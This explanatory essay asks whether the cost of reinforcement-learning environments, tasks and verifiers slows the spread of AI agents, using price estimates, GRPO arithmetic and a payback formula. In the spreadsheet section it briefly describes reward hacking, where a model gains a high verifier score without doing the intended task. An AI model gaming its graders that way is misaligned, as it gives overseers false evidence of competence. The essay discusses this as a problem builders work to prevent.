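# Does the cost of task-specific training data and environments slow the spread of AI agents?

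## How AI agents are trained for a job, and why the cost might slow them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, such as running code or using software. Developers have built agents for programming, customer service, research and other work. Each agent combines a large language model, which is a program that has learned from an enormous number of examples to produce text, with software that lets the model open files, click buttons or search the web.

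To train an agent for an occupation, developers create practice material: a copy of the software its workers use, tasks to carry out in it, and automatic checks on the results. They often pay people from the occupation to write the tasks. This material is expensive and slow to produce, and a developer that wants agents in many occupations may need a great deal of it. Some observers conclude that agents will spread slowly, one occupation after another. Others expect that enough varied practice will make a model competent at work it has never practised, in which case the expense would matter much less.

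### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts such material well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining is expensive, but developers do not repeat it for each job, such as accounting or logistics planning.

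Developers train a model for particular jobs afterwards, in post-training, which the Report describes as needing only moderate computing power but a lot of labour. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as a record of every step an expert took to finish an assignment. The other is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely.

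Fine-tuning can use a single good example, whereas RL needs several attempts at the same task that differ in quality, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. Fine-tuning is therefore the practical choice where good examples are easy to produce but attempts are hard to score reliably. A successful attempt from RL can later serve as an example for fine-tuning.

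### One spreadsheet task, from instruction to update

An environment is the simulated setting in which an agent acts. Barber and Denain's examples include a code repository, a replica of the Airbnb website and a copy of Excel. A task is one assignment inside an environment, with an instruction and a way of scoring the result. The verifier, which many sources call a "grader", is the test, program or judging model that does the scoring. A copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while coding environments more often hold just one.

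In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to edit spreadsheets. They used the real Microsoft Excel because the substitutes they looked at lacked functions or calculated some things differently. Each of their 5,928 training tasks had an instruction, at least one starting workbook and a finished workbook with the right answer. The problems came from a public Excel help forum. Coding agents worked out the finished workbooks from the forum discussions, and automatic checks removed the bad ones.

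In one of their simple tasks, the agent should check whether cell B1 holds the same entry on two sheets and, if it does, copy the value in D1 of the second sheet into the blank D1 of the first. In the rollout they print (a rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task), the model reads both B1 cells and finds the same street address. It then reads the value 15100 on the second sheet, writes it into the first with a few lines of code, saves the file and reopens it to check.

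The verifier then opens the saved workbook in Excel, recalculates it and compares the target cells with the answer file, after rounding numbers to two decimal places. A full match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Since only the target cells count, a rollout that damaged another part of the workbook could still score 1. Gaps like this can lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a verifier without doing what the task intended. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment, and one founder spoke of "many many iterations" to achieve it. Work with no single right answer is even harder to score, and the usual verifier for it is a second model with a rubric, a list of written criteria.

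Suppose the model makes 64 rollouts of the task, each in its own copy of the workbook so that they cannot overwrite one another, and 16 succeed. (Chi and colleagues made 16 rollouts per task; Barber and Denain heard the figure 64.) Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, then compares each rollout with the rest of its group. In the notation of *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), each rollout *i* receives an "advantage"

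*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *s*

where *r*ᵢ is its score, *r̄* the average score of the group and *s* the standard deviation of the scores. Here the average is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.44, so each success gets about +1.72 and each failure about −0.57. The update shifts the weights to make the steps in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failures less so. Then the slightly altered model tries the next batch. Chi and colleagues went through 60 such rounds with 64 tasks in each, roughly 61,000 rollouts in all.

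This formula gives a lone success a large advantage. With one success in 64 rollouts, *s* is exactly 0.125, so the success gets +7.875 and each failure gets −0.125. But if all 64 rollouts fail, or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The weights then stay the same, so the model learns nothing from the computation used to run the 64 rollouts.

How often this happens depends on the model's chance *p* of solving the task and the number *G* of rollouts. Koyluoglu gives the probability of a group with identical scores as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a task that the model solves 2% of the time, this probability is 85% with 8 rollouts, 72% with 16 and 27% with 64. This helps explain a rule of thumb among Barber and Denain's interviewees, who want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts before they consider a task usable.

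The waste can be large. Koyluoglu had a small model answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before training, and on 51.4% of them all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. A common remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard such groups and generate more until the batch is full, but the developer still pays for the discarded rollouts. Koyluoglu instead predicted which problems would give mixed results, and reached the same accuracy as DAPO with about half the rollouts. Algorithms that score each rollout against a fixed standard can update the model even from a unanimous group, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. Such a task therefore teaches nothing only under methods that compare rollouts within a group, but those methods are common enough for environment builders to take this into account.

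A training task is useful only to a model of a certain ability. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described an ideal mix of tasks that the model passes 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. The impossible tasks become learnable as training proceeds, and once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might drop it for a harder one. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as models improve, and someone has to keep paying for harder ones.

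### The argument in five premises

The reasoning from this training loop to a slow spread of agents has five steps.

- P1: Agents do a job reliably only after training on tasks like those of the job.
- P2: Developers must build the material separately for each occupation.
- P3: Building it takes much money, expert labour or time.
- P4: That cost will not fall quickly.
- P5: The pace of building therefore sets the pace of deployment.

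P1 is a claim about how models learn, and it depends heavily on the word "reliably". Before any RL, Chi and colleagues' model could do 19.3% of the tasks on a standard spreadsheet test, too few for an employer to trust it with the accounts. Better instructions and tools, with no training, had already raised that figure from 12.0%. RL on the team's 5,928 tasks then raised it to 23.4%, so practice accounted for 4.1 points of the total gain of 11.4. I would not infer much about the strongest models from that split, since this model was tiny by current standards and trained for about 40 hours on four chips, but it does show that practice on similar tasks is only one way to improve an agent.

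An accountant and a logistics planner both use spreadsheets, so one spreadsheet environment can serve both. P2 is true only if a lot remains to be built for each occupation after such sharing, and P3 is a claim about how large that remainder is. A developer pays this fixed cost once to make a kind of work trainable, however often the trained model is then used. The cost depends on what material already exists. Chi and colleagues needed no human experts for their training tasks because forum users had already supplied the problems and discussion for free. They add that specialised professional knowledge is much scarcer on such forums and often takes substantial expert effort to write down.

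P4 is a forecast, and it will be wrong if agents learn to build good training environments themselves or to pick up a new job from a little experience, as people do.

P5 depends on P1 through P4. If P1 is false, a developer can put agents to work in an occupation without building anything for it first. If P2 is false, one round of building prepares agents for many occupations at once, so there is no queue. If P3 is false, there may be a queue, but it moves quickly. If P4 is false, there may be a queue today that disappears within a few years, too soon to hold back deployment for long.

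Even all four together do not quite establish P5, because the slowest step determines when an agent is deployed. If a hospital takes five years to approve an agent that took one year to train, the training did not delay deployment. A developer could also build for fifty occupations at once and have all fifty ready after a single building period, however long each one takes. Agents for these occupations would arrive one by one only if they all depended on something scarce, such as money or people who can supervise the building.

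### Too expensive, too slow, or impossible

People who say that training material will hold agents back can mean different things, and what we should expect to see depends on which they mean.

People who say that cost slows the spread of agents may mean that training data and environments are too expensive. A single task commonly costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars, and a developer weighs the total fixed cost against what the trained agent will earn. An agent for a large, well-paid occupation earns back that cost, but one for a small occupation may never do so. Agents would then be common in programming and finance and rare in trades with few practitioners, and cheaper training material would directly shrink the gap.

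Or they may mean that building the training data and environments takes too long, even for a developer with plenty of money. Barber and Denain heard some support for this. One founder told them that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the real difficulty is managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly have a language model do the writing. A developer with a bigger budget can hire more contractors, but then has more work to check. If this is the main obstacle, agents will be slow to reach even lucrative occupations.

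Finally, some work may be impossible to turn into training tasks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that a model can practise in an environment if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that one can start a new attempt, make a great many of them, and score each one. The spreadsheet task easily meets all three conditions, but negotiating a merger does not, since the other side will remember the last attempt and the quality of the deal may take years to show. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, named planning a mission to Mars and writing a novel as work that is hard to verify. He was "almost certain" that a path to such work exists, because he already saw skills carry over from work that can be checked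 to work that is hard to check, but he had a little doubt. If he is wrong, extra spending on environments will not help much for such work.

### Expert systems, and the case for breadth

Expert systems faced a similar obstacle in the 1980s. These programs reasoned from rules that engineers had drawn out of human specialists. Mycin, a well-known example, diagnosed illness and prescribed treatment. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described typical systems as "sharply focused on a single task", with knowledge specialised for that task. Engineers had to go back to the experts for each new task. Researchers called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and Tom Gruber, who worked on it for his doctorate, gives it in *Knowledge Acquisition* as the main reason such systems never became ubiquitous. Businesses instead took up relational databases, which were far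 easier to build and maintain.

In an August 2025 post, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge sees today's training material as a return to that era on a larger scale, with experts now supplying examples instead of rules. Labs pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and record their reasoning, and they commission near-perfect copies of popular websites for agents to practise in. Millidge argues that if frontier models need all this, they still lack the core ability to learn that a human-level system would have, and that covering every human skill by hand would be inordinately expensive and very slow. He acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence. Dwarkesh Patel quoted the post in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and used it to pose a dilemma about learning on the job.

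The comparison is strongest on P3, since expert knowledge is still costly to write down. It is weaker on P1 and P2. An expert system started with only its rules, whereas an agent starts with what it learned in pretraining. Millidge himself observes that RL started to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the outset. Mycin was not a neural network, so its history can't settle whether a model that has learned one job gets better at another.

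Amodei expects generalisation from RL to improve as the training broadens. Patel had asked him why companies work so hard to teach models particular products like Slack if agents that learn on the fly are emerging or already here. Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei answered that it builds RL environments to get the model to generalise, not to teach it every possible skill. He compared this to pretraining. GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, was trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sweep of the internet and began to handle things outside its training data. He thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

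Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, make a similar prediction and estimate how much training it would take. They work at Mechanize, which builds RL environments, so they have a stake in the demand for them. They grant that models trained on a few narrow environments do badly outside them, but they expect a model trained across thousands of varied environments to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which they equate to six years of continuous human work. The training they propose would require tasks equivalent to about 10,000 years of such work. Building these environments would also be a huge project, but developers would pay for it once, and occupations for which nobody had built environments would benefit too.

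## What environments, tasks and verifiers cost

P3 is the claim that training material takes a lot of money, expert labour or time to build. A developer has to pay for the environment, the tasks and their verifiers, and people to check that all of it works. The developer then pays for the computing power to run the rollouts and, after a while, for new tasks to replace those that have become too easy for the model.

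Developers and vendors keep their contracts private, so most public figures come from interviews and leaks. The fullest set comes from interviews with 18 people that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. Nine spoke with them on calls and nine answered in writing. Some worked at "neolabs", newer model developers such as Cursor. The sample is small and anonymous, and many interviewees sell the goods whose prices they quoted. However, a neolab researcher confirmed the range that a founder had given for the price of a task.

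### Prices for environments and tasks

The simplest environments are copies of websites. Vendors hire overseas developers to reproduce a site such as DoorDash and charge about $20,000 per copy, according to the SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026). OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Five hundred would cost about $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

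A faithful copy of a complex product costs far more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of Slack, the workplace messaging program. A buyer might pay that much because poor copies are no use for training, and a lab researcher complained that most people have an AI model throw together a buggy website. Some developers can avoid this expense by using the real product. Google owns Sheets, Docs and Drive, and Chi and colleagues ran Excel itself.

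Several interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, especially complex software engineering tasks can cost as much as $20,000. Vendors seldom price the verifier separately because they sell it as part of the task, but it still takes a good deal of the labour. According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what should earn a reward. Humans still wrote most rubrics at the start of 2026.

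A few hundred tasks can cost more than the environment they run in. At $1,000 each, 300 tasks cost as much as the $300,000 Slack replica. A personal blog post, *The data industry is still immature*, repeats second-hand reports that Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $1 million per environment. That looks far too high for the environment alone, but the reports may include the cost of the tasks. A $300,000 replica with 500 tasks at $1,500 each would cost $1.05 million.

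The price also depends on who else may use the material. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A vendor with several customers can spread its development costs over all of them, and the newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes resold datasets as these firms' most profitable product. An exclusive price therefore overstates what it costs the industry as a whole to produce the material needed to train agents for an occupation.

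Other prices may be too low to cover the vendor's costs. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and buys from more than a dozen of them. They think it wants a crowded market that pushes prices down, and they point out that investors in the start-ups then bear part of the cost. If those investors stop doing so, prices could rise even if the work stays the same.

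### Expert pay and quality control

The usual price of a task would buy 2 to 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, a rate Ryan Greenblatt uses in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) for a decent software engineer. In practice it buys fewer, since the vendor also has to pay for management and checking and wants a profit.

Many workers earn much less than that. The data vendor Surge pays around $30 an hour on its Data Annotation Tech platform, according to the industry feature *Feeding the machine*. In China, platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance offer teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $15 to $75) per task, for work that can take hours. The tasks include drafting legal advice and assessing a company's profitability, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). These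 sums go to the worker, so they aren't directly comparable with the $200 to $2,000 that a developer pays for a finished and checked task, but they suggest that the expert's time can be a small part of the cost.

Checking the tasks accounts for some of the remaining cost. Another founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality kept the company from earning more. When a model fails a task every time, the task may be hard, or it may be impossible because its author left out a file. To find out which, the vendor has to pay a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer, which can double the expert labour on the tasks that took longest to write. Revising the verifiers to prevent reward hacking adds to the cost.

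Cheap labour does not remove this cost. Edwin Chen, who later founded Surge, was dismayed by the data that vendors sent him when he worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook. People without the relevant background had labelled it for minimal pay. According to *The data industry is still immature*, Chinese labs have had a similar experience and generally find it better to build environments themselves, which takes a lot of their researchers' time. Several Western developers are also doing more of the work in-house. Their spending on training material is then counted as salaries, and outsiders cannot separate it from other research spending.

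Developers have to keep paying for replacements, mainly for tasks. A developer that retires half of its 2,000 tasks in a year needs 1,000 new ones, which would cost $200,000 to $2 million at the prices above. Each new task probably costs more than the one it replaces, because it has to be harder. Environments last longer, and developers can reuse records of old rollouts in later stages of training.

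### Computing costs and Mechanize's forecast

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu predicted in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers would soon pay much more per task. Their company, Mechanize, would gain if buyers believed them. Their reasoning starts from the computing power a task uses during training.

They priced that computing power at $15 per million tokens, tokens being the pieces of words that a model produces. This was what customers paid for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A developer that uses its chips for training can't sell their output to customers, they argued, so the customer price is the true cost. Rollouts on demanding tasks were then about 100,000 tokens long. Epoch AI had found that such transcripts were growing fivefold each year, so Mechanize assumed 500,000 tokens for the near future. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run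 costs

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task.

Developers use a task more than once, in experiments and in the final training of several models. If they use it five times, the total cost is $2,400. With the August 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs. This is consistent with Mechanize's advice that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient.

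If a task uses $2,400 of computing power, a developer that buys a bad one for $100 wastes far more on computing than it saves on the task. Erdil and colleagues concluded that spending on tasks would rise in proportion to computing costs, and that within about a year developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected developers to rely less on automatically generated tasks and large numbers of low-paid contractors, and more on full-time experts who spend months on the work.

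Mechanize is right that expensive computing power makes it worthwhile to pay for better tasks, but it does not follow that the two costs should be about equal. If a $300 task teaches the model as much as a $3,000 one, the developer should buy the $300 task whatever the rollouts cost. Experiments are needed to measure how much extra spending improves a task, and Mechanize offers none.

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave a much lower estimate of computing costs. He guessed that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 of them for a hard software task, which gives $10 to $1,000 per task. He, too, thought it reasonable to spend an amount of the same order of magnitude on the environment. So the disagreement is mostly about the cost of a rollout, which Mechanize puts at $7.50. At Greenblatt's prices, the 320 rollouts that Mechanize assumes over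 a task's lifetime would cost $32 to $320.

Part of the gap is profit. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025 on running its models to earn $4.5 billion in revenue. If xAI's margins were similar, a million tokens priced at $15 cost it about $9 to produce, so Greenblatt's upper figure of $1 pays for about 110,000 tokens. That is close to the length Mechanize reported for demanding tasks in 2025. Its own figure fits rollouts five times as long that displaced paying customers. Mechanize's price therefore applies to a developer short of chips, but one with chips idle at night can train for less.

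When Barber and Denain's interviews appeared, about five months after the forecast, a few thousand dollars per task was still at or above the top of the normal range, although the rare $20,000 task shows that some buyers would pay even more. Developers were also still using large numbers of tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-hosting site GitHub. In September 2026, after the forecast year had ended, Alibaba and ByteDance were still buying professional work by the piece for the price of a meal or two. Mechanize's forecast seems to have been right for the most demanding tasks but too high for the typical one. Automation may lower prices further, as a later section discusses.

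All these estimates are for rollouts that run on a computer. In biology, an experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, so the attempts may be the largest expense in laboratory work.

### Total spending compared with computing

In September 2025, the news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Greenblatt thought that amount was plausible. He estimated total spending in 2025 at perhaps $30 billion for OpenAI and $6 billion for Anthropic. Five percent of those totals would be $1.5 billion and $300 million, respectively.

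He also calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. He counts an environment and its task as one unit, as is common in coding. Builders often produce many similar environments in one batch, so even environments at $100 each could involve a lot of labour. DeepSeek's 24,667 tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million at Barber and Denain's prices, so $1 billion is large compared with the cost of the tasks recently used to train a good model.

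The largest vendors of environments earn a lot of money, but they also sell many other kinds of human-made data, including labels and ratings that have nothing to do with agents. Scale AI, once the largest, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then absorbed most of the company, and several labs stopped buying from it because they did not want Meta to see what data they were requesting. Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge was earning close to $1 billion a year by early 2026. Companies that specialize in environments are much smaller. More than 35 companies had started selling environments, and most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers.

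The six largest Chinese AI labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, Forbes reported in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. This figure, too, covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments. If the estimate is roughly right, it is far less than Chinese companies spend on AI infrastructure. ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) gives a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on it this year. The $500 million is less than 0.4% of that sum, though the two groups of companies are not the same.

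Anthropic's figures allow a closer comparison. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, became public on October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $6.8 billion in all of 2025, which leaves about $4.5 billion for the second half of that year. Anthropic therefore spent roughly $13.4 billion on computing from July 2025 to June 2026. If it did spend $1 billion on environments over about the same period, that was 7 or 8 cents for every dollar of computing.

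The prospectus also sets an upper limit on data spending. With revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, Anthropic had operating costs of about $17 billion in those six months, about $8 billion of it for things other than compute. Some of this was equity compensation and similar non-cash items. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion without those items, which reduces non-compute costs to about $5.7 billion, including salaries, marketing, offices and training data. So the limit is loose, and data spending could have been well above $1 billion a year without being visible in these totals.

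Anthropic's computing costs have meanwhile grown faster, reaching $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every 16 days. Tully also counts $630 billion in long-term infrastructure contracts, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. For OpenAI, Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for research and development computing in 2026. They expected computing costs to far exceed spending on environments even at Anthropic, which was much smaller.

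Smaller developers may feel the cost more, because a Slack replica costs the same whoever buys it. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that in the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and development, and $48 million on everything except computing and staff. That $48 million includes its data purchases, so they equalled at most about a quarter of its spending on research computing. MiniMax's corresponding amounts for the first three quarters were $142 million and $86 million. The $48 million and $86 million also include other expenses, such as marketing, but data's share could still be much larger than at Anthropic.

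### A budget for one occupation

To roughly estimate the cost of training an agent for a new occupation from the prices above, we mainly still need the number of tasks. EconoTimes reports an example that the data vendor Mercor published in September 2026. Specialists prepared 1,928 tasks, and training on them raised the first-try success rate of one of Alibaba's Qwen models from 16.11% to 27.29% on a separate set of 480 tasks. Mercor sells this service, so it has an incentive to publish a successful case.

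The low and high estimates for an office occupation both assume it needs one faithful replica of a complex program, two simple website copies and 2,000 tasks, each with 320 rollouts over its lifetime. The low estimate uses $200 per task and Greenblatt's lowest price per rollout. The high estimate uses $2,000 per task and Mechanize's $7.50 per rollout.

| Part | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
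| One complex replica | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Two website copies | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 2,000 tasks with verifiers and checking | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Computing for 640,000 rollouts | $64,000 | $4,800,000 |
| Total | $804,000 | $9,140,000 |

Exclusive rights could multiply the costs in the first three rows by four or five, unless the quoted prices already include those rights. The total also leaves out what the developer spends on its own staff and on replacing tasks.

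These amounts are small for a large developer. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, covers 44 occupations. Preparing material for all 44 at these prices would cost between $35 million and about $400 million if the occupations shared none of it. That is well under the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending in a single year.

However, a model that gets 27% of its tasks right is not ready for a job. If reliable work requires ten times as many tasks, covering the 44 occupations would cost between $220 million and $3.9 billion. That is still less than Anthropic paid for computing in the second quarter of 2026, but enough that a developer would consider the return before spending it. A stronger model starts from a higher success rate and may need fewer tasks, though each would have to be harder.

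The amount of labour also looks manageable. At 10 hours per task, creating 2,000 tasks for each of the 44 occupations would take 880,000 hours, or about 440 people working full-time for a year. Ten times as many tasks would take 4,400 people. Vendors can probably find that many experts, but someone who understands both the occupation and the ways a model can cheat has to check all their work.

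## When the cost of training exceeds the value of the work

A developer that can afford to train an agent for an occupation will still want to know how much revenue the agent will bring in. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) ranks occupations by how feasible it is to train models for them with RL. It points out that the effect on employment also depends on whether the wages saved cover the cost of building the environment. A simple formula shows roughly when they do.

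### The payback formula

The payback time *T* is the number of years a developer needs to earn back the fixed cost of training:

*T* = *F*(1 − *t*) / (*m* × *a* × *w* × *L*)

- *F* is the fixed cost: environments, tasks and the computing power for training.
- *t* is the share of the needed skill that the model already has from training on other work. The developer gets this share free.
- *m* is the share of the value that the developer captures. If an agent saves an employer $100 and the employer pays $10 for it, *m* is 0.1.
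- *a* is the share of the occupation's work that agents take over. If agents do 20% of the work at a quarter of employers, *a* is 5%.
- *w* is the average annual wage and *L* is the number of workers.

In the examples below, *F* is $25 million, which pays for ten faithful replicas of complex software at $300,000 each and 5,000 tasks at $4,400 each. The $4,400 is the sum of $2,000, the top of the usual price range for a task, and $2,400, Mechanize's estimate for computing power. This budget exceeds the high estimate of about $9 million for one occupation, which covered only 2,000 tasks and one complex replica. The examples start with no transfer (*t* = 0), the developer capturing all the value (*m* = 1) and agents taking over 5% of the work.

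### Human resources specialists, geographers and one laboratory

**Example 1: a large occupation.** The United States had 912,430 human resources specialists in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). They earned $81,990 a year on average, or about $74.8 billion in total. Five percent of that is $3.74 billion, so the developer earns back its $25 million in 2.4 days. If reliable work took 20,000 tasks instead of 5,000, *F* would be $91 million and payback would still take only about nine days.

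**Example 2: a small occupation.** Geographers earn more, $102,350 on average, but the Bureau counts only 1,400 of them. Five percent of their combined wages is $7.2 million a year, which gives a payback time of 3.5 years. For the 3,450 historians, who earn $81,240 on average, the payback time is 1.8 years.

The result in the second example depends on how the occupation is defined. The Bureau lists 3,330 university geography teachers separately. If the same training material also let agents take over 5% of their work, the payback time would fall from 3.5 years to about one year. The Bureau's figures also leave out self-employed people and everyone who works abroad.

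**Example 3: a routine peculiar to one laboratory.** Suppose a laboratory spends $24,000 a year in wages, about a quarter of what a microbiologist earns, on a procedure that nobody else uses. A developer that spent $25 million training an agent to do it would need more than 1,000 years to earn that back. Even fifty tasks in a $20,000 environment, the price of a simple website copy, would cost $240,000 in total and take ten years to earn back. By then the laboratory would probably have changed its procedure. To break even within a year, the developer could spend at most $24,000, which would cover the environment and not quite one task.

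A developer can't capture all the value, because an employer that saved nothing would have no reason to switch. The table shows what happens if the developer captures 10% of the value, and what happens if 90% of the skill transfers.

| Work | *m* = 1, *t* = 0 | *m* = 0.1, *t* = 0 | *m* = 1, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources specialists | 2.4 days | 24 days | 6 hours |
| Historians | 1.8 years | 18 years | 65 days |
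| Geographers | 3.5 years | 35 years | 4 months |
| One laboratory's routine | 1,042 years | 10,417 years | 104 years |

The two changes make little difference to the decision about human resources specialists or the laboratory, but they determine whether anyone builds the material for historians and geographers.

Many occupations are close enough to the break-even point that skill transfer could decide whether training an agent is worth the cost. Suppose a developer captures a tenth of the value of the work and wants to recover the training cost within two years. With no transfer, the occupation's total wages have to be at least $2.5 billion a year, which is about 36,000 workers at the average US wage. Insurance underwriters together earn $9.9 billion, well above that threshold, while microbiologists ($1.8 billion) and landscape architects ($1.7 billion) fall below it. If half the skill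 transfers, the threshold drops to $1.25 billion, and all three occupations exceed it. A later section covers how much skill has transferred in experiments.

### Running costs, upkeep and rivals

The formula leaves out several things, including the cost of running the agent after training. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic kept about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models. At that margin, every payback time would be two and a half times as long.

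The cost of replacing training tasks can prevent a developer from ever recovering its initial investment. If the developer replaces half of its 5,000 tasks each year because they have become too easy, it spends $11 million a year on new ones. Even if it captured the full value of the geographers' work, $7.2 million a year, it would lose money every year and never recover the original $25 million. The historians' work is worth $14 million a year, so their payback time would grow from 1.8 years to more than eight, before any running costs. A developer could stop updating an agent for such an occupation, but customers would then have an increasingly outdated agent.

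Training an agent to do the work of human resources specialists would still be worth the cost if the developer captured a tenth of the work's value, kept 40% of its revenue after running costs and paid $11 million a year for new tasks. Under those assumptions, the developer would earn back its investment in 66 days.

Competitors may leave a developer little time to recover the cost of training material. Dwarkesh Patel's later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel thinks the gap is small because good data drives most progress and rivals can copy much of its benefit by training on a leading model's outputs. Once a rival offers the same skill, the price falls, and so does *m*. A developer could recover the cost of the human resources material within four months, but could do the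 same for the historians' material only if most of the skill transferred and the developer captured most of the value.

The formula also leaves out the delay before agents do 5% of the work. The developer has to pay for the material before it can sell anything, and employers may take years to adopt the agent. The 2.4 days therefore measure how small the cost is compared with the wages, not how soon the developer will get its money back.

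The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves employers' spending on benefits out of its wage figures, so employers save more than *w* when an agent does the work, which favours the developer.

### Macrophages, and the tasks that everyone does

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a case much like the third example. At a dinner, a biologist told him and an AI researcher that her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of white blood cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for this task.

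Patel's objection was about cost. The model would have to learn what macrophages look like on slides prepared the way this laboratory prepares them, and somebody would then have to build another training pipeline for each of the laboratory's later small tasks. A human assistant doesn't need these pipelines, and Patel thinks this is what makes human workers valuable.

The payback formula supports him as long as the work is peculiar to one laboratory. But many laboratories look for macrophages, so a company could sell all of them a general classifier that would only need adjusting to each laboratory's slides. That adjustment would have to be very cheap. If the whole skill costs $25 million, the general classifier has to supply 99.9% of it for the remaining $25,000 to pay for itself in about a year, at $24,000 a year.

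Patel goes further and argues that every job is full of such work. People do a hundred things a day that require judgment and knowledge of their own workplace, and these things change from day to day. He concludes that no predefined set of skills can automate even a single job. If he is right, the fixed cost will hold down *a* without keeping agents out of human resources altogether. Agents would take over the tasks that specialists do in much the same way at every company and leave the ones that depend on a particular employer's people and habits. He doesn't estimate how much work falls into each group, and the split surely differs between a payroll clerk and a head of research.

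In his later essay, he replies to the part of this argument that concerns common tasks. He still regards the training as extremely wasteful, with at least hundreds of experts writing examples and rubrics for each skill. He imagines a person who had to read every public GitHub repository before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who could then work on only one project at a time. A trained model can work on a vast number of projects at once, so the developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. Over one billion sessions, $25 million comes to 2.5 cents per session.

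Patel sees the labs' revenue growth as a sign that this works. He adds that some jobs bring problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. He includes software engineering, even though people expect agents to take software engineers' jobs first, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. He therefore explains why wasteful training can pay for the common part of a job, but he doesn't solve the macrophage problem.

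### The precedent of computer vision

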